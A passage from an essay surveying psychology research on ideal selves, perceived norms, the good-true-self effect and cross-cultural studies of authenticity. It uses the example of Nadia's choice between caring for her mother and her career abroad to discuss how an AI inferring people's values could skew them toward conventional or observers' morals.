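| Intelligent | 12 | Helpful | 11 |
| Friendly | 10 | Friendly | 9 |
| Artistic | 9 | Caring | 8 |

We would expect this overlap if people's ideals contained some of their duties. But the lists also differ in that people wanted to be happy, creative and artistic, and felt they ought to be trustworthy and caring. Participants also used 176 different words for their ideal selves, and even "kind" came from only about a quarter of them, assuming nobody listed it twice. Scott and colleagues did not group synonyms, so "generous" and "caring" were not counted towards "kind". People's ideals were therefore probably more alike than the number of words suggests.

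We can't infer from these figures how often people in general would say "kind". All 86 participants heard voices and had a psychiatric diagnosis, and most were women. Scott and colleagues collected the lists to study how the voices related to people's views of themselves. They also offered participants a sheet of 181 trait words to choose from, which may have made some answers more common.

Trait ratings allow a more direct comparison of moral and non-moral traits. For Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, 288 online workers rated how socially desirable 30 traits were and how well each trait described them. Half the traits were desirable and half undesirable. Averaging the published figures for the five desirable traits of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 7, gives:

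| Kind of trait | Examples | Desirability | Standard deviation | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Honest, fair | 6.48 | 0.83 | 5.90 |
| Ability and drive | Competent, creative | 6.29 | 0.91 | 5.56 |
| Sociability | Warm, easy going | 6.19 | 0.95 | 5.05 |

People thus agreed slightly more about moral traits than about the others. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because when most people rate honesty at 6 or 7, their ratings can't differ much. The trait closest to Nadia's problem is "family orientated", which Tappin and McKay counted under sociability. It had the lowest average of the 15 desirable traits (5.87) and the largest standard deviation (1.17), meaning people disagreed about it most.

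These are ratings of social desirability, so participants may have answered according to what they thought society approves of. The ratings are therefore better evidence about the norm than about anyone's ideal self. Still, ideals may really be more uniform than conduct. *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* reports that work teams and organisations differed more in how warmly or coldly their members actually treated one another than in how members would ideally behave.

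Tappin and McKay's ratings can also be used to estimate how far two people's profiles would agree. If different people's departures from the mean are unrelated, the correlation between two raw profiles should be roughly

*V*(means) / (*V*(means) + *V*(people)),

where *V*(means) is the variance of the trait means across the list and *V*(people) is the variance between people on a typical trait. For all 30 traits, this is about 5.9 / (5.9 + 0.87), or 0.87. For the 15 desirable traits alone, it is about 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.82), or 0.07. The second figure is probably somewhat too low, because *V*(people) includes differences in how generously people rate everything, and these don't affect a correlation. Still, the gap is enormous. People agree almost completely that honesty is better than deceit, but much less about whether honesty matters more than competence or warmth.

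So a researcher can make people's ideals look nearly identical by including the vices, or quite individual by leaving them out. For an AI that helps people plan their lives, the desirable traits are usually more relevant. Nadia has to choose between devotion and ambition, both of which people around her admire. Knowing that she shares their dislike of callousness won't help her choose.

### Being good and getting better

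Although kindness and honesty rank high among ideals, *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020) found that both participants and people who knew them well wanted less change in the participants' honesty, compassion, fairness and similar traits than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. In the study, 800 participants rated their own traits and how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well also rated them and said what changes they would like to see.

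The difference was starkest among participants' three strongest wishes. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, reports that in one of the study's two samples, becoming less anxious was a top-three wish for 48 percent of participants and becoming less depressed for 44 percent. Becoming more compassionate was a top-three wish for only 9 percent, and becoming more moral in general for 3 percent.

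Gander and Wagner found much the same among 2,792 German speakers and 6,787 English speakers. On average, people wanted more of all 24 strengths, but the wish was weaker than average for honesty, kindness, fairness and forgiveness, and stronger for bravery, perseverance, hope and self-regulation. About a thousand of the German speakers then picked one strength to train for eight weeks, from the five they most wanted to increase. Sixteen percent picked self-regulation, 1 percent kindness and fewer than 1 percent fairness.

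These results are consistent with the evidence that ideals are full of morality, because a person can have a high ideal for a trait but little wish to change it. Suppose Nadia rates her honesty at 6 and her ideal honesty at 6.5, but her calmness at 3 and her ideal calmness at 5.5. Honesty is the higher ideal, but she wants five times as much change in calmness. The gap between a person's actual and ideal selves can also narrow while the ideal stays the same. In a thesis on counselling, Cade found that clients came to see themselves as closer to their ideal selves, while their ideals did not move significantly toward their actual selves.

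People may have little interest in moral change because they care less about becoming more moral than about becoming happier or more effective, or because they think they are already good enough. Tappin and McKay's figures support the second explanation. The gap between a trait's desirability and people's self-ratings was about 0.6 points for moral traits, 0.7 for ability and drive, and 1.1 for sociability. Participants rated others much lower than themselves, giving their own trustworthiness an average of 6.10 and the average person's 4.30.

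Sun and Goodwin have evidence that self-satisfaction is not the whole explanation. The wish for moral change was still weaker after they controlled for people's current ratings, so someone who rated themselves equally honest and productive would still tend to want a bigger increase in productiveness than in honesty. This doesn't quite rule out self-satisfaction, since people may think a rating of 5 is enough for honesty but not for productiveness. But friends and relatives, who had less reason to flatter the person, also wanted less moral change in them.

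In *What's In It for Me?*, Sun and Berman (2025) ran four studies with British participants to test several explanations for why people prioritize other improvements over moral ones. They found support for two: people thought they were already highly moral, and they thought other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals. The studies ruled out the idea that people see moral traits as harder to change.

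London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, based on an interview with Berman, reports that participants expected to gain less from becoming more moral than from other changes, but did not think it would make them worse off. Berman suggests that people see morality as something like a minimum, so falling below a certain level is very bad but nobody has to rise above it. If so, people could have demanding moral standards and rarely mention them as goals.

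An AI that learned only from change goals would therefore get a less moral, and perhaps less conventional, picture of its users than one that asked them to describe their ideal selves. Gander and Wagner found that people's change goals were related to how closely a strength was connected with well-being, but not to how closely it was connected with moral character or how much people thought their country valued it. But an assistant that knows only what Nadia wants to change could miss the honesty she takes for granted, and help her become more successful by means she would find shabby.

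Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023), 954 of them were visitors to YourMorals.org, a moral psychology research website, who may think about morality more than most people do. The most common answer was to become more compassionate, and more people wanted to increase the good they did than to reduce the harm. They were most motivated to change when they thought it would improve their own well-being.

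The question assumed that participants had some moral improvement to make, so the answers show what comes to mind when people think of moral improvement, but not how much they wanted it. What came to mind is close to the "kind" that topped the lists in Melbourne. One participant, quoted in WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, hoped to "practice more kindness toward others in daily life". Hardly anyone would disagree with this, partly because it leaves open what the kindness would consist of. Visiting a sick mother, paying for a nurse and not snapping at a colleague are all kind.

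Tappin and McKay likewise note that people differ considerably in which behaviour they take as a sign of a moral person. People therefore agree less about what to do than their shared words suggest. If an AI fills in the details with what people usually do, it can make an ideal more conventional than the person intended, as with Nadia's "devoted".

### What people think their peers want

So far we have used the group's average ideal to represent the norm, but people may be wrong about what that average is. In one form of this mistake, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, people wrongly believe that most others disagree with them and go along with what they think the others want.

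In *Uncovering Pluralistic Ignorance to Change Men's Communal Self-descriptions, Attitudes, and Behavioral Intentions*, Van Grootel, Van Laar and colleagues (2018) looked for pluralistic ignorance among 64 heterosexual male students in Belgium. The students rated how well 26 traits described the ideal man, then predicted how their fellow students would answer. Some traits were communal, such as warm, and others were agentic, such as competent or dominant.

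| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Communal traits | Agentic traits |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own ideal man | 4.75 | 4.93 |
| Their guess at their peers' ideal man | 4.46 | 5.02 |

The men's own ideal was about half a standard deviation more communal than the one they attributed to their peers. The small difference on agentic traits could easily have been due to chance. If the students answered sincerely, they overestimated how traditional their male peers' ideal was.

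The students may have been flattering themselves, since people like to think they are more enlightened than average. The "ideal man" also differs somewhat from an ideal self, because a student can think the ideal man is warm without much wanting to be warmer himself. Even so, "the prevailing norm" could mean either of two numbers here, and an AI might learn the wrong one. It would put the norm for communal traits at 4.75 if it learned from these students' own ideals, but at 4.46 if it learned from what they say other men expect. In the second case, it might nudge each of them toward a standard that few of them hold.

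Such mistakes can also affect how people see themselves. In a second study, Van Grootel and colleagues gave 319 young Belgian men different accounts of what their peers valued in a man. Men who learned that their peers valued communal traits more than people assume described themselves as more communal and were less inclined to hide communal activities in future. The shift was strongest among men who read that communal and agentic traits go well together. The researchers measured self-descriptions, intentions and attitudes, so it is unclear whether the men's ideals also changed.

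## Whose morals do people read into the true self?

The people in these surveys described their own ideals or guessed at their peers'. Guessing what one particular person aspires to is a different task, and the guesser can draw on their sense of who that person really is. Nadia's oldest friend, who thinks of her as a homebody, may take "more devoted" to mean moving back. Her colleague, who thinks of her as an engineer, may take it to mean longer phone calls.

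People consistently attribute what they regard as morally good to a person's true self more than what they regard as bad, a tendency called the good-true-self effect. The main experiments on the effect did not ask about ideal selves, so they bear on value learning only if people who have to guess someone's ideals rely on their view of what that person is like deep down.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

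Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, tested the effect with short stories about people who change. In one story a deadbeat father becomes a loving one, and another version reverses the change. Participants then attributed the change to the man's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect of his being"), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others") or neither.

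The 130 participants attributed improvements to the true self more often than they did declines. Both stories contain the same two kinds of conduct in opposite orders, so an observer who thought that people's latest behaviour reveals who they are would have answered both in the same way.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans; other researchers have found the effect in several other countries. Theirs was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Lee and Feldman removed names and genders from the stories and asked participants to imagine someone "different from you in almost every way". Each participant read about four people who had changed for the better and four who had changed for the worse, in matters such as drinking, parenting and the treatment of ethnic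 minorities. Another four had changed in morally neutral ways, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

| Measure | Good changes | Bad changes | Neutral changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants chose the true self as the cause | 68% | 54% | 36% |
| Person is now true to their deepest self (nine-point scale) | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Change reflects the true self (0 to 100) | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
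| Change reflects the surface self (0 to 100) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Good changes scored higher than bad ones on every measure of the true self, but the difference is one of degree. Strohminger and colleagues had summarized earlier research as showing that people attribute bad changes to the surface self. Lee and Feldman's participants attributed even bad changes to the true self more than half the time, and they attributed good and bad changes to the surface self equally. Neutral changes scored lower than bad ones on two of the measures, presumably because people think that becoming cruel reveals more about someone than coming to prefer cats to dogs.

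The effect also varied between stories. Sixty-five percent of participants attributed a recovery from alcoholism to the true self, compared with 35 percent for a descent into alcoholism. In the forced choice about a boss, the pattern reversed: 44 percent saw the true self in a change for the better and 59 percent in a change for the worse. Perhaps participants suspected that a boss has other reasons to start behaving well at work. The nine-point ratings, however, slightly favoured the improved boss.

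### Good by whose standards?

Nearly everybody approves of a drinker getting sober. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants gave each of the good changes an average moral rating between 67 and 84. These stories therefore cannot show whether observers were applying their own morals or ones that nearly everyone shares. To find out, Newman, Bloom and Knobe wrote further stories about changes that Americans disagree about, and Lee and Feldman repeated this study too.

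Four of the people in these stories changed in a conservative direction: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, or from being unpatriotic to being patriotic. Four others changed in a liberal direction. One went from denying global warming to supporting the environment, one from sexism to egalitarianism, and one from greed to generosity, while the fourth stopped vandalising abortion clinics. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life, and that this true self had now emerged.

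| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

(Lee and Feldman's running text swaps the two conservative averages. These figures come from their table of means, and their breakdown by strength of political conviction agrees with it.)

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes toward their own side's values, while independents hardly distinguished between liberal and conservative changes. Participants' politics mattered more for the conservative changes, whose ratings rose from 4.34 among the extremely liberal to 7.03 among the extremely conservative. Over the same range, ratings of the liberal changes fell only from 6.22 to 5.54. Conservatives also approve of generosity and of not vandalising clinics, which may be why they were fairly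 willing to see the true self in the liberal changes.

The political difference was much larger than in the original study, which had 201 participants. One possible reason is that Newman, Bloom and Knobe made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", while Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, so those who chose a side were more committed. Americans may also have become more politically divided between the two studies.

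A report of someone's true self therefore partly reflects the rater's own values. Liberal and conservative raters differed by 1.74 points in their average rating of a conservative change. In the less divisive stories, average ratings of good and bad changes differed by 1.58 points. The two studies worded their questions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that who does the rating can matter about as much as how the person changed.

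Raters who know the person might do better. Lee and Feldman's participants had only a brief description of a stranger, and some complained that they could not tell why the person had changed. But a person's conduct does little to change the belief that their true self is good. Stichter (2021) points out in *The true self as essentially morally good* that people assume this goodness instead of inferring it from good behaviour. When Strohminger and colleagues reviewed the research, they knew of only one manipulation that had eliminated the tendency, which was to tell participants outright that someone was bad deep down. An observer who believes Nadia is a devoted daughter deep down may therefore keep believing it even if she often forgets to phone.

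### What people think others value

Liberals and conservatives might also disagree because one camp identifies the true self with considered beliefs and the other with feelings. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an experiment from the original paper that is evidence against this explanation. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexual behaviour but concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded that it was wrong. All participants then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

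Someone who always identified the true self with reflection would count both beliefs as part of it, and someone who always identified it with feeling would count neither. Liberals tended to count the tolerant belief but not the disapproving one, and conservatives did the reverse. According to Strohminger and colleagues, many participants placed both the tolerant man's belief and his distaste in his true self, so people do not always choose between the two.

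The problem remains when people are asked what someone values, with no mention of the true self. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe discuss an earlier experiment about a man called Jim. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race but sometimes feels a pull toward equality and acts on that. In both versions, he wishes he didn't feel the pull. People tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination but that the second Jim did value equality.

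Neither Jim endorses his pull. Participants who credited the second Jim with valuing equality were therefore following their own view of what is right rather than what he endorsed. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe attribute this to beliefs about the true self. They found that these beliefs statistically accounted for the difference in how participants judged the two Jims. In a further experiment, they changed the beliefs directly to see how this affected other judgments.

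Yudkowsky's story of Fred, who wants to murder Steve but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, resembles the first version of Jim. Readers who agree that Fred doesn't really want to murder Steve could be following Fred's ideals or their own, because the two coincide. They would conflict if Fred sincerely believed that he ought to kill Steve and wished that he could stop feeling merciful. In that case, many readers would probably still say that the real Fred was merciful.

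### The observer's morals and the community's norms

None of this yet amounts to a pull toward conventional morality. The pull is toward the observer's own values, which may or may not be those of the community. The earlier formula for bias shows the difference if we replace the norm *n* with *r*, the weight that an observer thinks Nadia should give to caring for her mother:

*t* = *e* + *b*(*r* − *e*) + noise.

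Suppose again that Nadia endorses a weight of 4, that the prevailing norm is 8, and that *b* is one half. Her oldest friend agrees with the norm and estimates Nadia's view at 6 on average. Her colleague thinks 2 is enough and estimates it at 3. Their estimates average 4.5, which is close to the 4 she endorses. If both observers had instead been drawn to the norm, regardless of their own views, both would have estimated 6.

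The two kinds of pull are hard to tell apart when most observers share the norm. Three aunts who each believe in a weight of 8 would arrive at 6 by relying only on their own moral views. They would introduce their own community's norm, as would people hired to rate an AI's answers.

Lee and Feldman looked for a direct link with norms by asking how far each change was in line with them. The correlations with true-self ratings were small:

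| True-self measure | Type of change | Correlation with perceived norms |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Good | −0.01 |
| Forced choice | Bad | 0.02 |
| Nine-point scale | Good | 0.15 |
| Nine-point scale | Bad | 0.09 |
| Nine-point scale | Liberal | 0.21 |
| Nine-point scale | Conservative | 0.16 |

Even a correlation of 0.21 means that one rating accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the other. The forced-choice question may have shown no link partly because it described the surface self as what a person learned from society, which encourages people to attribute norm-following behavior to the surface self.

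Lee and Feldman treated this analysis as exploratory, and the correlations cannot establish cause. People may see conduct as more authentic because their community approves of it. They may also adjust their idea of the norm to fit what they find authentic, as Lee and Feldman suggest. Or their own morals may influence both their authenticity ratings and their norm ratings. For the clearly good and bad changes, the correlations between moral ratings and norm ratings were mostly between 0.40 and 0.70, so people who approved of a change tended to call it normal as well.

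*The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity* (Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young, 2017) provides better evidence for an influence of shared norms. It compares moral beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as whether murder is wrong, with controversial ones, such as whether abortion is wrong. In the first study, 103 Americans imagined that a pill had changed a single feature of someone called Chris, and rated how much Chris had become a different person, from 0 to 100 percent. They then answered the same questions about themselves.

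| What the pill changed | Chris | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs | 43% | 41% |
| Controversial moral beliefs | 36% | 35% |
| Memories | 36% | 36% |
| Preferences | 27% | 28% |

In a later study with 115 people, shared moral beliefs counted 17 points more towards identity than controversial ones. This suggests that people don't simply place morality at the centre of identity. Heiphetz and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because participants cared more about shared beliefs or because losing them would damage more relationships. It shrank to about 10 points when they adjusted for how important the beliefs were to participants, and to about 8 when they adjusted instead for the expected damage to relationships. They favoured the relationship explanation, partly because importance no longer clearly predicted the answers once both factors were in the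 same analysis, although it came close.

The experiment concerns whether someone remains the same person, which is a slightly different question from what their true self is like. Beliefs about murder and abortion also differ in ways other than how widely they are shared, since someone who came to approve of murder would be frightening in any society. With those reservations, the experiment is evidence that agreement within a community affects what people regard as central to a person, beyond the effect of how much they care about the issue themselves.

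Research on psychopathy, however, provides some evidence that observers do more than apply prevailing norms. Strohminger and colleagues report that people with above-average psychopathy scores do not treat morality as the most important trait when they judge whether another person is still the same. These participants presumably know what their neighbours condemn, so they should have answered like everyone else if observers were only applying those norms.

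### Morality, manners and private matters

Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2020), in *Is the True Self Truly Moral?*, took a different approach to the role of norms, using social domain theory from developmental psychology. The theory divides social knowledge into three domains. According to *Two Dimensions of Moral Cognition as Correlates of Different Forms of Participation in Bullying*, the moral domain covers fairness, rights, harm and welfare; the conventional domain covers rules that depend on an authority; and the personal domain covers matters of the self and its inner states.

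Even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports that three-year-olds think it wrong to hit someone even if the teacher allows it, but accept calling the teacher by first name if the teacher agrees. They say hitting is wrong because it hurts.

According to Lee and Feldman's summary, Lefebvre and Krettenauer found that people see the true self more strongly in moral changes than in conventional or personal ones. Domain theorists use "conventional" for rules that an authority could change, such as forms of address, which is narrower than a community's prevailing morality. They class a ban on cruelty as moral, but it is also part of conventional morality in the broader sense wherever people accept it. The finding therefore suggests that people read a community's weightier norms into the true self more than its manners.

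People can disagree about whether a norm is a matter of morality or custom. Nadia's aunts may see living nearby as a moral matter because they believe that a daughter who moves abroad harms her mother, while her colleagues may see it as a custom of certain families. If the pattern holds, the aunts will be more likely than the colleagues to think that Nadia's true self wants to live nearby, even though they all know the same facts about her.

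### Feeling like oneself

An assistant could ask Nadia herself instead of relying on outside observers, but people also see their own true selves as morally good, even more so than other people's. Lee and Feldman's participants rated the moral goodness of their own true self at 82.8 out of 100 and that of the average person's at 71.8. For moral badness, the ratings were 15.0 and 27.2. Strohminger and colleagues had described the true self as an exception to people's habit of flattering themselves. These figures support that view only in that participants thought well of both their own true self and the average person's.

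The same slant appears when people report how authentic they feel. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) review several such findings in *Understanding the Relationship Between Perceived Authenticity and Well-Being*. Christy and colleagues (2016) found that people felt more authentic after reflecting on something moral they had done than after reflecting on something immoral. Drawing on the same research, Stichter adds that people who feel they have done something morally wrong become less certain of who they truly are.

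Social approval seems to have a similar effect even when morality isn't involved. Jongman-Sereno and Leary (2016) linked feelings of authenticity to behaving in positive, socially valued ways. Fleeson and Wilt (2010) found that people, including introverts, felt more authentic when they acted outgoing than when they acted reserved. If an introvert feels most like herself at a party, that feeling probably doesn't reflect her temperament. Mood may explain some of this, since people also feel more authentic when they are cheerful.

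Rivera and colleagues argue that feeling authentic is more than feeling good about oneself. In one of their studies, a measure of authenticity correlated with self-esteem at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and moral memories raised feelings of authenticity by more than self-esteem could account for. This makes the moral slant harder to remove. If Nadia told an assistant that she feels most herself when she visits her mother, the assistant could not correct for the slant simply by allowing for her mood.

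People also tend to see their true selves as similar to who they hope to become. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which 125 students were told that the true self consists of the characteristics "that define who you really are", even if they sometimes act differently. The students then rated how much this self overlapped with their past, present and future selves. They tended to think they were closer to their true selves than when they left high school, and would be closer still by the end of the term. Rivera and colleagues report that people also see changes for the better as movement toward the true self and changes for the worse as movement away from it. Asking people who they really are may therefore elicit something close to their ideal selves.

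Feeling authentic is linked to benefits for some people but not others. Seto and Davis (2021), in *Authenticity predicts positive interpersonal relationship quality at low, but not high, levels of psychopathy*, examined how these benefits vary with callous traits. Koldas (2021), in *The Personality Factor*, describes their first study, of 380 college students. Among students low in psychopathy or sadism, those who felt more authentic had higher self-esteem, less depression, less hostility and steadier relationships. Among students high in these traits, authenticity did not predict such benefits. A second study, of 486 people aged 19 to 76, found the same pattern for psychopathy and relationships. Koldas writes of negative consequences, but the results she reports for authenticity mostly show a lack of benefits.

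Callous people might still believe they are good. Dolan (2024), in *Narcissists, psychopaths, and sadists often believe they are morally superior*, reports research in which people with higher levels of these traits tended to rate their moral character as better than average, despite showing tendencies toward immoral behaviour. Someone can therefore feel authentic and think well of their own character while behaving in ways most people would condemn. An AI would be misled if it treated their self-report as a description of their conduct, or if it assumed that everyone's authentic self must be kind.

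### Why would people think that others are good deep down?

One explanation is psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that a hidden essence makes a thing what it is. People think this way about animal species, for example, and the true self may be their idea of an individual's essence. They also tend to regard essences as good. Strohminger and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged that nations, rock bands, universities, scientific papers and conferences kept more of their identity when they improved than when they got worse.

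People may also believe in good true selves out of motivated optimism, because the belief is comforting or helps them trust one another. Strohminger and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because people also think conferences are good deep down, and hardly anybody has a reason to want that. Stichter quotes De Freitas and colleagues, who were surprised to find that people who say most human beings are awful also consider them good in their true selves. This is a further difficulty for the explanation, since misanthropes should hold the belief less if optimism produced it.

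Strohminger and colleagues also argued that self-flattery should make people rate their own true selves above others', and that no such difference existed. Lee and Feldman's 11-point gap weakens that argument, but it doesn't make self-flattery a complete explanation, since participants still rated the average person's true self as much more good than bad. Essentialism could explain why people see everyone's true self as good, with some vanity raising their ratings of their own.

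Rivera and colleagues propose that people share a lay theory, an everyday belief about how life works, that to live well they should let their true self guide their decisions. People learn this idea from films, self-help books and advice to "just be yourself", and then take feeling authentic as a sign that they are living the way people in their culture are expected to. Rivera and colleagues cite an American survey in which participants rated ways of reaching satisfying decisions on a seven-point scale. Following one's true self averaged 5.89, thinking rationally 5.80, following one's ideal self 5.48 and following one's ought self 4.65. Fewer than 4 percent disagreed with following the true self.

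Other experiments suggest that belief in a true self has effects whether or not a true self exists. Changing how well people thought they knew their true selves also changed how satisfied they were with decisions they had already made, even though those decisions could not have become any truer to them.

The lay theory explains why people care about authenticity better than it explains why they expect a stranger to be good inside, and Rivera and colleagues themselves trace the belief in true selves partly to essentialism. But the lay theory helps explain the introverts who feel authentic when they act outgoing. Essentialism alone doesn't explain why an introvert's essence would be sociable, whereas introverts in a culture that admires sociable people might learn to feel that they are living well when they act that way.

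However, the political results limit how much the lay theory can explain. American liberals and conservatives may all believe in following the true self, but they disagree about where it leads and don't seem to share a single picture of the good life.

Essentialism doesn't explain why people think of a good essence as mainly moral, rather than clever or beautiful. Strohminger and colleagues suggest that people may see morality as the purpose of a human being, much as cutting is the purpose of a knife. Or people may watch one another's morals closely because relationships depend on them, which fits findings by Heiphetz and colleagues about beliefs that hold a community together. If relationships are the reason, prevailing norms should directly influence judgments of the true self, even among observers who privately reject those norms.

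Nobody has yet separated these possibilities cleanly. Lee and Feldman recommend experiments that manipulate social norms. For instance, researchers could tell some participants that most people now disapprove of a certain way of life, check that the participants' own opinions haven't changed, and test whether they become less likely to see that way of life as part of someone's true self.

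## Do ideal and true selves differ across cultures?

Most of the true-self experiments described so far used American participants, and Americans often hear advice to be true to themselves. An AI will also serve people who grew up with other ideas of what a person is. Observers elsewhere will show the good-true-self effect only if they think in terms of a true self and believe it is good. How the effect would change an AI's behaviour then depends on what those observers count as good. People in two countries might agree that everyone is good deep down but disagree about whether the good Nadia would be at her mother's bedside or at her desk abroad.

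### People who think badly of people

The misanthropes Stichter mentions took part in two American studies that De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 280 people online and excluded 18 who failed an attention check. A questionnaire measured misanthropy, for example by asking whether other people will take advantage of you if you let them. Each participant also read six stories about people who had changed, either all for the better or all for the worse. Some participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each person was now true to their deepest self. Others rated how likely each person was to go back to their old ways.

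Misanthropic participants were more likely than others to expect reformed characters to relapse, but misanthropy had no detectable effect on the true-self ratings. Participants who scored above 5 out of 7 on misanthropy still gave improved characters an average of 5.92 and worsened ones 4.10. Whether a character improved or worsened accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in their ratings. Their 1.8-point gap is close to the 1.6-point gap that Lee and Feldman later found among Americans in general.

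A second study, with another 280 people, avoided the phrase "true self". In one story, a professional assassin called John decides to quit, but is tempted by the money and kills again. In another version, he decides to carry on, but gives in to his feeling that killing is wrong and looks for peaceful work. John acts against his own decision both times, so in a sense he is equally weak-willed. Yet earlier research had found that Americans see more weakness when he gives in to the money, apparently because they think his true self wants to stop killing. The most misanthropic participants did too, rating his weakness at an average of 6.31 out of 7 when he gave in to the money and 2.46 when he gave in to his moral feeling.

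Those extreme groups were small, with 39 people in the first study and 29 in the second. Only about half of each full sample answered the relevant question, so the studies could have missed a modest effect of misanthropy, though probably not a large one.

### Four countries

De Freitas and colleagues then compared the United States with Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Psychologists often describe American culture as independent, meaning that people focus on the inner attributes that make someone unique. They describe the other three as interdependent, meaning that people see themselves as part of a web of relationships. To check this, the researchers asked participants to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am". Coders who did not know the hypothesis classified the answers, and each participant's score was the share of interdependent answers minus the share of independent ones.

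Participants then read twelve of Newman, Bloom and Knobe's stories, with local names for the characters, and answered the same forced-choice and nine-point questions as Lee and Feldman's participants.

| | United States | Colombia | Singapore | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 119 | 204 | 102 | 126 |
| Interdependence score | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Good changes attributed to the true self | 63% | 42% | 44% | 54% |
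| Good changes, nine-point scale | 6.65 | 6.07 | 6.14 | 5.99 |
| Effect of the type of change, forced choice | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Effect of the type of change, nine-point scale | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

(The effects are partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in the answers that depends on whether a change was good, bad or neutral.)

In all four countries, people saw more of the true self in good changes than in bad or neutral ones. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ significantly between countries on either measure, even though Americans described themselves in clearly more independent terms.

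The countries did differ in how readily people attributed changes to the true self. Americans attributed 63 percent of good changes to it, and Colombians only 42 percent. Since the gap between good and bad changes was about the same, Americans must also have attributed more of the bad changes to the true self. So the preference for good over bad seems to vary less across countries than the habit of explaining people by their true selves. De Freitas and colleagues ran the comparison of good changes only after seeing the results, and the samples differed in more than nationality. The Americans were online workers with an average age of 36, while the others were university students in their early to mid twenties. Forty percent of the Singaporeans failed the attention check, compared with 11 percent of the Americans.

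The researchers assumed that people in all four countries would approve of the same changes, so the results do not show how much people in those countries agree about what is good.

### Should the true self decide?

People could believe that the true self is good without thinking that it should guide decisions. In *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked 654 people in the United States, China, India, Singapore and South Korea whether they believed it should, and agreement was high in all five countries. *The Role of the True Self in the Search for Meaning*, an article by researchers on the same project for the existential psychology society ISSEP, adds that the four Asian samples, like Americans, rated following the true self among the most effective ways to make decisions.

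Kim and colleagues also measured whether participants were individualists or collectivists, and whether their outlook was "horizontal" (seeing people as equals) or "vertical" (accepting rank). The horizontal outlook mattered more. Collectivism is compatible with belief in the true self, since someone can believe both that she should follow her true self and that her true self is a devoted daughter.

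A larger study suggests that people in many places like to make up their own minds. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025) presented 3,517 people in 12 countries, including two Indigenous communities, with six everyday dilemmas. They could rely on their intuition, think privately, ask friends or follow the crowd. Intuition or private thought was the most common preference in every society, though the preference was weaker where people think of themselves in terms of relationships. But participants expected their fellow citizens to be about as likely to ask friends as to decide alone. Like the Belgian students who thought their peers' ideal man was more traditional than their own, they may have overestimated how much others conform. The study did not cover true selves, and people who think a problem through alone may still be thinking about their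 duties.

Feelings of authenticity are also similar across cultures to some extent. Slabu, Lenton and colleagues (2014), in *Trait and state authenticity across cultures*, found that Americans described themselves as more authentic in general than people in China, India and Singapore did, but the experience of feeling authentic or inauthentic at a particular moment was more similar than different across the four countries.

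### What the anthropologists doubted

In early 2017 the International Cognition & Culture Institute hosted an online symposium on *The True Self*, the review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman. Several contributors doubted that the kind of evidence in the review could show much about humanity.

Radu Umbres, in *Anthropological doubts about the moral “true self”*, objected that the Colombian, Russian and Singaporean participants were university students. Students in Bogotá or Tomsk have probably absorbed Western ideas about the self, and they know what psychologists expect of people answering a questionnaire. Umbres wanted studies of people with little or no Western-type schooling, in small societies without a dominant moral religion, using methods that make sense to them.

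Strohminger conceded in *Nina Strohminger's response* that students may differ from villagers, but replied that most research on cultural differences in the self also relies on students and still finds differences. The students in De Freitas's study described themselves differently from Americans, so the method can detect some cultural variation. This partly answers the objection, but students could keep a local way of describing themselves and still pick up the idea of an authentic inner person from films and songs.

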